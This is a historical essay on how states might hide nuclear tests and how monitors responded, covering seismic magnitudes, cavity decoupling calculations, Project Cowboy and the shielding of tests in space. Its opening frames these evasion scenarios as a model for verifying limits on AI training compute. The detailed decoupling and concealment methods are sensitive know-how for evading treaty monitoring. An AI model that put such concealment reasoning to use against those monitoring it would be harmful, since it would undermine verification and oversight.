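# How a state could hide a nuclear test: evasion scenarios and monitoring since 1958, and their use for undeclared AI training compute

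## What a test ban monitor has to do, and how the question arose in 1958

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states not to set off nuclear explosions, either anywhere or in certain places such as the atmosphere. States test nuclear weapons to improve the designs, so a state that kept testing in secret could gain an advantage over those that obeyed the ban. From 1958 on, American, British and Soviet negotiators argued over whether anyone would notice a secret test. Some physicists and seismologists worked out how a state might hide an explosion, then asked which instruments would detect it. An evasion scenario is a detailed account of this kind, describing how a party could break an agreement without others detecting or identifying the breach. Since 2023 analysts have begun to write evasion scenarios for possible agreements to limit the training of AI models, where the cheater would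 have to hide computer chips and data centres.

### What an explosion sends through the ground

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, in tons or kilotons (kt, thousands of tons). On 19 September 1957 the United States conducted the 1.7 kt RAINIER test under the Nevada Test Site, the first underground nuclear explosion that left all its radioactive products in the rock. When a bomb explodes in the open air, distant instruments can detect its pressure wave, radio pulse and drifting debris. When one explodes deep underground and nothing leaks out, a monitor can detect only the shaking of the ground.

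That shaking travels in several forms, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council review for the US government. P-waves (P for "primary") arrive first, and they push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does with air. S-waves ("secondary") shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P-waves. Seismologists call both of these body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves spread along the Earth's surface.

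The strength of the seismic waves depends on how the bomb sits in the rock. In a coupled explosion, the rock fits tightly around the device. The National Research Council explains that much of the energy then goes into melting and deforming the rock, and the seismic waves are larger than those from an explosion in a large cavity.

Seismologists calculate an event's body-wave magnitude, written mb, by measuring the P-wave at each station that recorded it, correcting for distance and depth, and averaging the results. The scale is logarithmic. An event of magnitude 3 makes waves a tenth as strong as one of magnitude 4, and there are about ten times as many events above 3 as above 4. Small explosions are therefore hard to monitor, because their signals are weaker and have to be distinguished from many more natural events.

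For a coupled explosion, magnitude follows from yield Y, in kilotons, by a rule of this form:

mb = a + b log(Y)

Both constants come from past tests. The National Research Council uses 0.75 for b for tests above about 1 kt, which reflects the practice of burying larger devices deeper. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1 kt shot, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. It depends on how well the region's rock carries P-waves, and is 4.05 for Nevada and 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan and China's test site at Lop Nor. For a 5 kt explosion, b times the logarithm of the yield is 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.52, so the magnitude is 4.57 in Nevada and 4.97 in Kazakhstan. A reading of 4.57 means 5 kt in Nevada but only about 1.5 kt in Kazakhstan, so an analyst who used the wrong region's constant would misestimate the yield by a factor of more than three.

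The strength of a test's seismic signal also depends on the rock around the bomb. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early technical disputes, reports an American finding from 1962 that a test in loose alluvium gives a signal one seventh as strong as a test in tuff, a volcanic rock, and one fourteenth as strong as a test in granite. Using alluvium would not reliably hide a test, however, because the explosion would most likely leave a hollow visible from above. In December 1961, the 3 kt GNOME shot in New Mexico salt produced larger signals than a 5 kt shot in Nevada tuff, although American scientists had expected salt to give the weaker signal.

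### Detection is not identification

Detecting an event means noticing that it took place, and identifying it means establishing what kind of event it was. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismic stations had detected the RAINIER shot out to 250 miles (400 km). After an outcry from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that, over 24 hours, the same recording contains numerous signals about as large as RAINIER's. A single signal at one station is therefore weak evidence of a test, and analysts have to match signals from several stations to a single place and time before they can ask whether the source was a bomb. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported to the US National Security Council that the American network of the day could detect underground explosions of 10 kt or more with 90 to 100 percent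 certainty but could not identify them as nuclear.

Most of the seismic events that a monitor has to sort are earthquakes. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Identifying Seismic Events* (1988), counted about 7,500 a year worldwide at magnitude 4 or above, of which some 183 occurred on Soviet land. Many can be identified by their location and depth. If an event lies under the ocean and underwater microphones detected nothing, it was an earthquake. So was any event that seismologists can confidently place below 15 km, since the deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were at about 2.5 km and many earthquakes start below 10 km. But depth estimates can be badly wrong where nobody has calibrated for the local rock. The GNOME nuclear test took place about 350 metres down, but the first seismic estimate put it at about 130 km, a depth at which it would have been classified as an earthquake.

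Another test compares P-waves with S-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and radiate mostly S-waves, with P-waves roughly a fifth as strong. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so its ratio of P-waves to S-waves is usually higher. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialised in quarry blasts, proposed a version of this test in the early 1960s and called it "lonesome P". It proved unreliable because many nuclear explosions also produce S-waves. The ratio became dependable only in the 1990s, after careful work with regional waves, which are recorded within about 1,600 km of the source. The National Research Council gives examples of explosions of a few tons that were identified from high-frequency regional signals.

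For larger events, the most robust test compares the size of surface waves with that of body waves. Earthquakes break rock over a wide area and produce long, slow surface waves much more efficiently than explosions, which are small, sudden sources. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the maximum for explosions with regional waves of the same size. Seismologists now compare the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, with the body-wave magnitude, mb. One American explosion in the Aleutians had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. The method is less reliable below about mb 4.5, where distant stations have difficulty detecting an explosion's surface waves. It also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical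 one, which pushes on the rock in much the same way.

### The Conference of Experts

Hardly any of this was known in 1958. Governments took up the subject because of fallout. In 1954 the American BRAVO test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died, and protest against testing in the atmosphere grew from there. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a long series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts first study whether anyone could police a ban. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations.

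The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air or the ocean. For underground explosions, their only nuclear data came from the RAINIER shot. They relied on "first motion" to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop at some of them. The Western side wanted a clear first motion at five stations or more, and this rule largely determined the size of the network. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt would take about 650 posts.

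The delegations closed the gap by relaxing the goal to 5 kt. Their agreed plan, based on a proposal by the head of the British delegation, Sir William Penney, called for 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships. According to Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account that the CIA released in 1993, each post would have about 30 specialists, and posts would be 1,000 km apart in earthquake-prone areas and up to 3,500 km apart in seismically quiet parts of the ocean. This "Geneva system" was to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. Only on-site inspection could identify the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The system would detect 1 kt explosions but distinguish only a small share of them from earthquakes. Inspectors would look for fresh shafts and signs of supply traffic, and might have to drill many hundreds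 of feet for a radioactive sample.

TIME called the result a "nearly trickproof control system". Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, disagreed. He complained that the experts had never discussed deliberate evasion, and wrote that in a contest between bootlegger and police the bootlegger has the advantage. His complaint was a little too broad, since by Scoville's account the delegates argued almost to the end about whether a tester could shield a bomb to suppress its radio signal. The Western side also refused to rely on existing seismic stations because their hosts could easily falsify the records. But the 5 kt figure for underground shots assumed that the tester did nothing to weaken the signal. Scoville doubted that Moscow was planning to cheat, because its delegates had pressed for sensitivity down to 1 kt, which would have made cheating harder.

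### How the 5 kt claim came apart

The claim stood for less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out a last test series in Nevada, HARDTACK II, which included eight underground explosions. Two of these, LOGAN at 5 kt and BLANCA at 19 kt, produced enough seismic data to check the experts' assumptions. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator James Wadsworth told his Soviet counterpart that the 90 percent threshold was nearer 20 kt than 5 kt.

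Part of the trouble was that the readings from the seven best stations near RAINIER now seemed unusually large, and American seismologists cut the test's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. An explosion of a given yield therefore matched smaller earthquakes, which are more common. First motion had also proved harder to read than the experts supposed, because the first swing had to be three times as large as the background noise, not twice. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

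Soviet delegates raised a minor objection, that the instruments differed from those the conference had specified, and a stronger one about distance. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km from a source, a layer in the upper mantle spreads the waves out and leaves a "shadow zone" of faint signals. The Americans included stations in that zone in their averages, which lowered their magnitude estimates for LOGAN and BLANCA.

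Romney's count of ambiguous earthquakes was far too high. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the number in the Soviet Union and China had turned out to be about zero a year. Romney had assumed some 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, whereas a later count found about 7,500, and he had underrated what the proposed network could detect. His formula also equated magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kt, but later work put it at about 10 kt in Nevada and 2.5 kt at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The critics were right about first motion, which seismologists soon found very unreliable. They could not have known that surface waves would provide a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes, which was discovered too late to help the negotiators.

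### The treaties, and the network that exists

The talks that followed stuck on inspections. Washington at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered three. The American figure later came down to 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work, but Moscow would not go above three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The agreements since 1958 are these:

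- 1958 to 1961: a moratorium, under which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961.
- 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It leaves underground tests alone and sets up no monitoring system.
- 1974: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, by which Washington and Moscow limited underground tests to 150 kt from March 1976.
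- 1996: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions and has not entered into force.

Nobody built the Geneva system. The CTBTO, the CTBT's organisation in Vienna, runs its successor, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The plan for the IMS includes 50 primary seismic stations that report continuously, many of them arrays of instruments, and 120 auxiliary ones that supply data on request. It also includes 60 stations to detect infrasound, which is very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 to detect sound in the oceans, and 80 to sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that fission produces. The CTBTO detects and locates events, but the treaty leaves it to the member states to identify them. They may also use their national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors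 and other intelligence.

### Why a monitor needs evasion scenarios

A figure such as "90 percent at 5 kt" describes how a network performs against a tester who takes no precautions. A state that has signed a ban and means to break it will take precautions, so the Office of Technology Assessment insisted that analysts judge any identification capability against the evasion schemes a cheater could carry out. It estimated that successful muffling could make a 1 to 10 kt explosion look like a chemical blast of 10 to 100 tons, or an earthquake of magnitude 2 to 3. The monitor then needs a network that can identify events of that size, which is much harder.

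Scenarios also correct the opposite mistake of treating every gap in the record as a chance to cheat. The same 1988 analysis estimated that a network outside the Soviet Union would fail to identify about 18 of the roughly 180 earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above on Soviet land each year. A cheater has to choose the time of a test in advance and faces a nine in ten chance that the monitor will identify it, so he cannot count on 18 unidentified tests a year.

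How much risk a cheater would accept is a matter of judgement, but a scenario can make the assumption explicit. *Seismological evasion*, a study of hiding a test behind an earthquake, counts the evader as successful if the chance that three or more stations detect the explosion is below 10 percent, and the monitor as successful if that chance is 90 percent. Between those two levels, neither side could be confident. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* concludes that no monitoring technology can offer absolute assurance against very small tests, and calls a verifiable comprehensive ban a contradiction in terms. It is a contradiction only if verification means certainty. Scoville thought much less than certainty would deter a violator, provided that inspectors could visit the unidentified events and a random sample of smaller ones.

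When American scientists described in 1959 how a large cavity might muffle a bomb, Soviet diplomats disapproved and asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to evade it.

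## The big hole theory and the first experiments, 1959 to 1960

Harold Brown, who had worked on the estimate of 650 control posts, and Hans Bethe, a physicist who chaired a US government study of test ban monitoring, had described the idea for American officials before it offended the Soviet diplomats in 1959. In *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, they wrote that a tester could excavate a large chamber before the shot and perhaps cut the energy that reaches distant stations by a factor of 10. The paper is undated, but it reports drilling at the RAINIER site four months after the test, so they finished it in January 1958 at the earliest.

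They thought the best place for such a chamber might be a salt dome, a large body of salt that has pushed up through the surrounding rock. A tunnel 150 feet (46 m) wide and 3,000 feet (910 m) long would work nearly as well as a spherical hole of the same volume, but it would be expensive and might cave in after one shot. Brown and Bethe expected that a tester could make 5 kt look like 0.5 kt, but they doubted that anyone could make 50 kt look like 5 kt, because a deep hole has to be smaller than a shallow one to stay open. Richards and Zavales recount that Teller levelled his complaint about evasion at Bethe's study too, although Bethe had plainly considered evasion.

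### From gas pressure to a weaker signal

The factor of 10 was an informed guess. In March 1959 four physicists at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US government, replaced it with a calculation in their report *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. They were Albert Latter (the brother of Richard Latter, Brown's partner in the 650-post estimate), R. E. LeLevier, E. A. Martinelli and W. G. McMillan.

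A coupled explosion permanently pushes the surrounding rock outward. RAINIER briefly opened a hole 55 feet (17 m) in radius, which then collapsed. In a large cavity, the bomb heats gas, which presses on the wall. If the pressure is low enough, the rock behaves elastically, giving slightly like a spring without breaking or flowing. This weakens the seismic signal, an effect physicists call decoupling. The decoupling factor is the ratio of the seismic amplitude of a coupled explosion to that of a decoupled one of the same yield.

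The calculation starts with the pressure. Murphey (1960), in *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite*, a report from the Sandia Corporation, reproduces the RAND equations. If the energy W spreads evenly through a cavity of volume V, the pressure p on the wall is

p = (γ − 1) × W / V

Here γ (gamma) is a property of the hot gas that fixes how much of its energy appears as pressure. Murphey uses 1.2.

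This pressure pushes the wall outward. In elastic rock, the wall of a cavity of radius a moves by p × a / 4μ, where μ is the rock's rigidity, or resistance to shearing. Multiplying that movement by the area of the wall gives the increase in the cavity's volume:

ΔV = 3 × (γ − 1) × W / 4μ

The formula does not contain the cavity's radius because a larger cavity has a lower pressure but more wall for the gas to push on, and the two effects cancel. Once the cavity is large enough to keep the rock elastic, the tester gains nothing by making it larger.

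Over long distances the Earth filters out rapid vibrations, so a distant station records mainly slow ones. *The Effect of Plasticity on Decoupling of Underground Explosions*, a 1960 RAND memorandum by Latter, Martinelli, Mathews and McMillan, states that the strength of these slow waves is proportional to the permanent increase in volume of any sphere that encloses all the damaged rock. The decoupling factor can therefore be found by comparing this increase for an explosion in solid rock with the increase for the same explosion in a large hole.

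In the RAINIER test, rock 110 m from the 1.7 kt bomb moved outward by 15 cm, so a sphere of that radius grew by about 23,000 cubic metres. For the same yield in a large salt cavity, the formula gives an increase of only 80 to 110 cubic metres, using Murphey's two estimates of the rigidity of salt. The ratio of the two increases is between about 210 and 290, before a correction for the different speeds of sound in the two rocks. The RAND figure was about 300. The ratio should hold for any yield, because ΔV is proportional to W, and *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and Teller, 1959) reported that the signal from coupled explosions is also at least roughly proportional to W.

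The factor of 300 compares an explosion in a salt cavity with a coupled explosion in Nevada tuff, so it combines the effect of the hole with the effect of the rock. RAND made this comparison because the Geneva experts had rated their network using data from RAINIER, a test in tuff, and the question in 1959 was what that network would miss.

### How large the hole has to be

The formula for ΔV holds only while the rock stays elastic, so the cavity must be large enough to keep it elastic. Mathews and McMillan describe three ways the rock can fail. The overburden pressure, which is the weight of the overlying rock per unit area, squeezes the cavity wall, while the gas stretches it. In sound rock, the wall starts to crack when the average gas pressure exceeds three times the overburden pressure. If the rock already has cracks, gas can force them open once its pressure exceeds the overburden pressure.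 The strictest limit comes from the brief pressure spike when the bomb's shock wave reflects off the wall, which can make the rock flow like putty.

To stay below this last limit, RAND specified 70,000 cubic metres of cavity per kiloton for salt at a depth of about 1 km. At that depth, the figure means that the average gas pressure should not exceed half the overburden pressure, a rule later analysts call the Latter criterion.

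The rule makes it easy to work out the hole for 1 kt. The overburden pressure at 1 km in salt is about 200 bars, or 200 times the pressure of the atmosphere, so the gas may reach 100 bars, which is 10 million newtons per square metre. One kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules. The volume is then

V = 0.2 × 4.2 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 84,000 cubic metres

A sphere of that volume has a radius of 27 m. RAND's figure of 70,000 cubic metres gives just under 26 m, and the small difference could come from a slightly lower γ. The National Research Council's 2012 review gives about 25 m, scaled from a real nuclear explosion in a cavity. This is close agreement, given that the RAND physicists had no such explosion to work from.

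The volume of the hole needed is proportional to the yield, so its radius grows with the cube root of the yield. By RAND's figure, a 10 kt explosion needs a spherical hole with a radius of 55 m, and a 100 kt explosion needs one with a radius of 119 m. A deeper hole can be smaller because greater depth allows a higher pressure, but it is harder to keep open.

### A panel signed by both sides

The White House asked for a second opinion, and in March 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner examined the theory. Both Bethe and Albert Latter signed its report. The panel calculated that a cavity in hard rock could in theory muffle an explosion by a factor of about 700. If the Geneva system could detect 5 kilotons, a tester could in theory hide 3.5 megatons. The panel added that the size and cost of the hole would make this very difficult. At the pressure the panel assumed, the cavity would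 be about a kilometre across.

The panel's formal conclusion was much more modest. Berkner told the White House in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that a suitable shot chamber could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". Part of his evidence came from the HARDTACK II series, in which the EVANS shot had produced a signal one tenth as strong as that of TAMALPAIS, a shot of about the same yield, although nobody had tried to muffle EVANS.

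The gap between 700 and 10 reflects how much the panel did not know. It had no measurement of the pressure at which rock stops behaving elastically, and it admitted to being "entirely ignorant" about cracks. It therefore used a pressure of 50 atmospheres as an example, half of what the Latter criterion allows at 1 km, and calculated a cavity radius of 33 m for a 1 kt explosion. The gas in the cavity might reach more than 100,000 °C and blast material off the wall, and the recoil would add to the signal. The tester could hang thin foils inside to absorb some of the heat. The panel also could not explain why its theory predicted a shock about 30 times weaker than seismologists had recorded from bombs exploded in the open air.

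Its report also contained the beginnings of a countermeasure, a denser network of stations. The factor of 700 applies to vibrations below about one cycle per second, which are all that a station can easily record from more than 2,000 km away. Stations 170 km apart could pick up vibrations of about 10 cycles per second, for which the panel put the factor at 350 for a signal the size of a 1 kt shot. A dense network would therefore just detect a decoupled explosion of 350 kt. This loophole was still enormous, but it was a tenth the size of the other one, and the tester could not keep the stations at a distance if the treaty allowed them.

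### Project Cowboy

The panel wanted experiments, first with chemical explosives and then with nuclear ones. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons, carried out the chemical experiments as Project Cowboy, about 800 feet (240 m) down in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana.

Murphey's list of shots, which gives the day and time of each, shows that Cowboy ran from 17 December 1959 to 4 March 1960. Four of the 17 shots took place in December and only two in March. Richards and Zavales date Cowboy to March 1960, while *Analysis and Reduction of Data Recorded Under Project Cowboy*, a report by Texas Instruments, dates it to early 1960.

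Eight of the charges exploded in two spherical cavities, one 12 feet (3.7 m) in diameter and the other 30 feet (9.1 m). The other nine were coupled shots in drill holes, for comparison. Each charge was made of TNT pellets and weighed between 20 and about 2,000 pounds (9 to 900 kg). On 13 February, the crew fired 954 pounds in the larger sphere and, an hour later, 1,003 pounds in a drill hole. Before each cavity shot, they pumped out most of the air, as a nuclear tester might. Instruments on the surface recorded the shaking out to 100 km, and most of the useful data came from those 14,000 and 22,000 feet (4.3 and 6.7 km) away.

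Several teams analysed the results. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) gave RAND's interpretation within two weeks of the last shot, and *Project Cowboy* (Adams and Allen, 1960) was Livermore's final report. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* appeared in a geophysics journal. Murphey used gauges in the salt, mostly within 200 feet (60 m) of the charges, and had to extrapolate to larger distances. All the factors below compare a shot in a hole in salt with a coupled shot in salt.

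| Analysis | Wall stays elastic | Wall pushed past its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Latter | 120 | 30, then about 15 with twice the charge |
| Adams and Allen | 100 | 20 at six times the overburden pressure |
| *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* | 100 | 30 and 10 |
| Murphey | 40 to 100 | 15 |

The theory had predicted 132, according to Adams and Allen, so the elastic results were a success for RAND. The results in the right-hand column were a surprise, because decoupling faded gradually, whereas physicists had conjectured that it would disappear as soon as the wall gave way. A cavity too small for the yield is called overdriven, and even the most overdriven shot in Cowboy produced a signal 10 to 20 times weaker than a coupled one. The 1,000-pound shot damaged the sphere so little that the crew used it again for the 2,000-pound one. The loss is probably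 gradual because cracks reach further from the wall as the charge grows, but the rock beyond them still behaves elastically.

### The 20-kiloton claim

Latter concluded from the overdriven shots that a tester could put 20 kt into a cavity that by the elastic rule was large enough for only 1 or 2 kt, and that the Geneva system would not detect it. He noted that cavities of that size already existed. His conclusion mattered more to the negotiations than the factor of 300, because it meant a tester could avoid most of the digging.

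He started from the 2,000-pound shot, which showed that a cavity about 30 times too small still gave a decoupling factor of about 15 relative to a coupled shot in salt. To compare it with RAINIER, he multiplied the factor by 2 or 3, because he thought a coupled shot gave a stronger signal in tuff than in salt, and got 35. A 20 kt explosion would then look like about 0.6 kt in Nevada, below the 1 kt that the Geneva system could detect.

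The weakest part of the argument was multiplying by 2 or 3. Cowboy included no shots in tuff, and Latter inferred the factor from the difference between the measured 120 and the RAND estimate of 300, which assumes that the 300 was correct. The GNOME test later suggested the opposite, that salt gives a stronger signal than tuff. Without the extra factor, a 20 kt shot in an overdriven cavity would produce a signal like that of a coupled 1 to 2 kt shot in salt. The Geneva system would probably have detected that but could hardly have identified it.

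The figure of 30 is doubtful as well. Mathews and McMillan put the greatest pressure in Cowboy at five times the overburden pressure, and Adams and Allen put it at six. The elastic rule allows only half the overburden pressure, so the cavity was 10 to 12 times smaller than the rule requires. The cavity for Latter's 20 kt device would be 10 to 20 times smaller than the rule requires, which is at or beyond the limit of what Cowboy tested.

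Depth made the extrapolation harder. In the mine, the overburden pressure was only 50 bars, and five times that barely exceeds the strength of salt. At a depth of 1 km, five times the overburden pressure is 1,000 bars, and the salt would flow. Flowing salt transmits pressure almost undiminished, as a liquid does, which would make the signal larger. Mathews and McMillan calculated the effect under various assumptions about how salt stiffens as it deforms. Under the assumption they thought best for heavy overdriving, the signal at five times the overburden pressure was about 8 times as strong as from an elastic cavity, compared with about 10 times in Cowboy. That supports Latter, but their calculation left out the pressure spike, and they asked for better data on salt.

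Cowboy used TNT, so its results might not apply to nuclear explosions. Its largest charge was about a thousandth of a kiloton. Latter argued that tests with chemical explosives would, if anything, underestimate decoupling, because the pressure spike from a nuclear explosion is too brief to move the cavity wall much. Murphey agreed that Cowboy proved decoupling for chemical explosives but declined to extend his figures to nuclear ones. A coupled nuclear explosion starts at a far higher pressure than TNT, and the pressure in a cavity would rise and fall differently. Even with TNT, the gas pressure a tenth of a second after the 954-pound shot in the larger sphere was about two thirds of what the simple formula predicted. Murphey concluded that only a nuclear test could establish the decoupling factor for nuclear explosions. His argument was stronger, because Latter relied on theory for the very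 point that needed testing.

### The theory at Geneva

News of the theory reached the negotiators while they were still arguing over the HARDTACK II data. On 13 April 1959, President Eisenhower proposed a treaty banning only the tests that inspectors could police, those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev refused, saying that all tests could be policed and that the Americans would keep testing underground and in space.

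In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, advised his successor, George Kistiakowsky, to disclose the theory of "the Latter Hole" to the Soviets in full at Geneva, including its uncertainties. He also wanted to propose an agreement on experiments to test the theory. These had to include nuclear explosions, because he doubted that anything less would convince anyone. He reasoned that if a hole muffled explosions by a very large factor, the United States might have to drop the underground part of a ban. If the factor was small, the negotiators would have a solid basis for designing a monitoring network. If Moscow refused the experiments, Washington would at least look sincere. Killian hoped to have results in two years rather than three to five.

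In late 1959 Bethe and Latter disclosed the theory to a working group of Soviet, British and American scientists. Bethe later said that the Russians seemed stunned, because the big hole implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings the Soviet scientists accepted that the theory was valid but said nobody had proved it could work in practice. The British had fired small charges of TNT in cavities that summer, and their results seemed to support the theory. The group could not think of a way to defeat the scheme and broke up without a joint statement.

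The Soviet reply was fair, because a correct theory did not show that anyone could dig the hole. American estimates were optimistic. Latter reported that construction engineers thought a cavity for 100 kt was feasible. Berkner's panel had looked at washing a million cubic metres out of a salt dome, enough for about 7 kt at the cautious pressure it assumed, and expected this to take six months to a year and cost 4 to 7 million dollars. It thought the main problem was finding a dome close enough to water. None of these estimates dealt with keeping the work secret. Decades later an essay in Forum on Physics & Society called the theory "undeniably correct" but asked how anyone could build a cavity more than a hundred metres across without being noticed, and then keep it from collapsing. By RAND's figure, a spherical cavity 100 m across would fully decouple only 7 or 8 kt.

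In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kt in Nevada tuff. In March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, provided that the parties also observed a moratorium on tests below it. Because the threshold applied to the seismic signal and not to the yield, the treaty would have allowed a large explosion if a big hole muffled it enough, and only the moratorium would have forbidden it.

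Moscow also agreed to joint research, but Killian's nuclear experiments did not follow. Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against the Americans using the shots to develop weapons. They had some reason to worry, since the US Defense Department planned to add studies of weapons effects to the shots. The two sides never agreed on the safeguards, and Washington postponed the experiments indefinitely. The United States did not explode a nuclear device in a salt cavity until 1966.

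## Tests in space and at high altitude, and the Vela satellites, 1958 to 1979

A state that could not dig a large hole might launch its bomb into space instead. In September 1959 a group of American and British scientists, including Bethe, Brown and Albert Latter, concluded that a cheater might even prefer space after comparing the costs. The US State Department later published their *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* (1959).

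Space had advantages for hiding a nuclear test. An explosion far above the atmosphere does not shake the ground or leave local fallout, and the tester can reduce the radiation that reaches detectors by testing farther away. But space, unlike rock, contains almost nothing to absorb that radiation.

Scoville reports that the experts of 1958 discussed explosions above 30 to 50 km only in theory and made no recommendations. They expected satellites to detect gamma rays and neutrons from hundreds of thousands of kilometres away, but recognised that a tester might shield the bomb. In March 1961 James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in 1958, sent the US government a fuller assessment by a panel he chaired. Fisk (1961, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*) reported that the existing American network had almost no ability to detect explosions above 30 to 50 km and would miss even a megaton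 (1,000 kt) explosion at extreme altitude.

### How far a tester would have to go

In empty space, the energy from an explosion spreads evenly over a growing sphere. If a bomb radiates energy E, the energy S that crosses each square metre at a distance R is

S = E / 4πR²

A detector can distinguish the signal from natural radiation only if S is above some minimum. The range at which S falls to that minimum grows with the square root of the yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful is detectable about 3.2 times as far away.

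Fisk's panel estimated that satellites available within four years would detect an unshielded 100 kt explosion out to 60 million km, two fifths of the distance to the Sun. A 100 kt bomb releases 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules. If all of that escaped as radiation, the energy reaching each square metre of a detector at that range would be

S = 4.2 × 10¹⁴ / (4π × (6 × 10¹⁰)²) = 9 × 10⁻⁹ joules

By the same rule, a 1 megaton explosion would deliver this much energy at 190 million km. The panel's own figure was 200 million.

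The minimum value of S was the least certain part of such estimates. Physicists understood the bomb's radiation well but had few measurements of the natural radiation in space that might mask or resemble it. The panel therefore warned that even a signal recorded by several instruments would give only "a strong presumption of a nuclear explosion".

### Distance, the Moon and shields

Distance alone would hide a test well from a weak monitoring system. If the monitor had only ground stations, the tester would have to send the bomb about 1 million km away, less than three times as far as the Moon. If the monitor had satellites in high orbits, the bomb would have to go about 100 million km, which would require a more capable rocket and a much longer flight.

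Fisk's panel thought existing Soviet rockets were adequate for testing in space. Using American costs, it estimated that preparing a test between 1 and 10 million km away would cost about 100 million dollars, with another 10 to 12 million for each further launch. A 50 kt test in an underground cavity would cost about 7 million if the tester used the cavity three times. Testing in space would also take about twice as long, after two to four years of initial development, and would provide fewer measurements of how the bomb performed, though the panel considered them enough to develop weapons.

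A tester could also hide an explosion behind the Moon or the Sun, which would block its X-rays and gamma rays. In a January 1959 paper, summarized in a document archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD, Richard Latter proposed six satellites at about six Earth radii to detect gamma rays from nearer tests, and about three in low orbits to detect X-rays from more distant ones. More satellites around the Moon and the Sun would cover the hidden regions. Fisk's panel thought that the first satellites could not detect a shot behind the Moon, but that detection would be possible once the monitor had satellites in orbit around the Sun.

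Shielding was the most troublesome scheme because it was cheap. A bomb in space gives off much of its energy as X-rays, which a layer of material can absorb. In May 1959 a working group under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that ground stations could detect even low-yield unshielded bombs at 100,000 km. The stations would look for the bomb's own light and for the glow its X-rays cause in the upper atmosphere. In *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian* (1959), Panofsky added that a tester would struggle to hide the light but might well hide the X-rays.

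Fisk's panel calculated that a shield weighing only 100 to 200 pounds (45 to 90 kg) would cut the distance at which satellites could detect a 100 kt explosion from 60 million km to 1 million km. By the inverse-square rule, that is equivalent to a signal 3,600 times weaker. The joint American and British group had been less pessimistic, and thought that satellites could detect a shielded explosion of several hundred kilotons out to some tens of millions of kilometres. The estimates may differ partly because the panel assessed a simpler, more reliable system than the best one possible.

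The monitor had several ways to counter shielding. Satellites orbiting the Sun would raise the weight of the shield to several thousand pounds, presumably because the tester would have to enclose the bomb rather than only shade it from the Earth. X-rays striking a shield also produce a radio signal, which the panel considered a promising way to detect shielded bombs. Most importantly, the tester needed a rocket, and American intelligence had a high chance of detecting major launches from known Soviet ranges. The panel also suggested inspecting every space vehicle before launch, but inspectors might have to take the vehicle apart to find a bomb, and even a government with nothing to hide could object to that.

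### The Geneva working group of 1959

American, British and Soviet scientists took up these questions in Geneva as Technical Working Group I, and reported on 10 July 1959. According to TIME, they agreed in less than three weeks. They recommended five or six satellites of several thousand pounds each, and equipment at the control posts on the ground. They also discussed satellites around the Sun but did not firmly recommend them. Fisk reported that the system was to include them if necessary.

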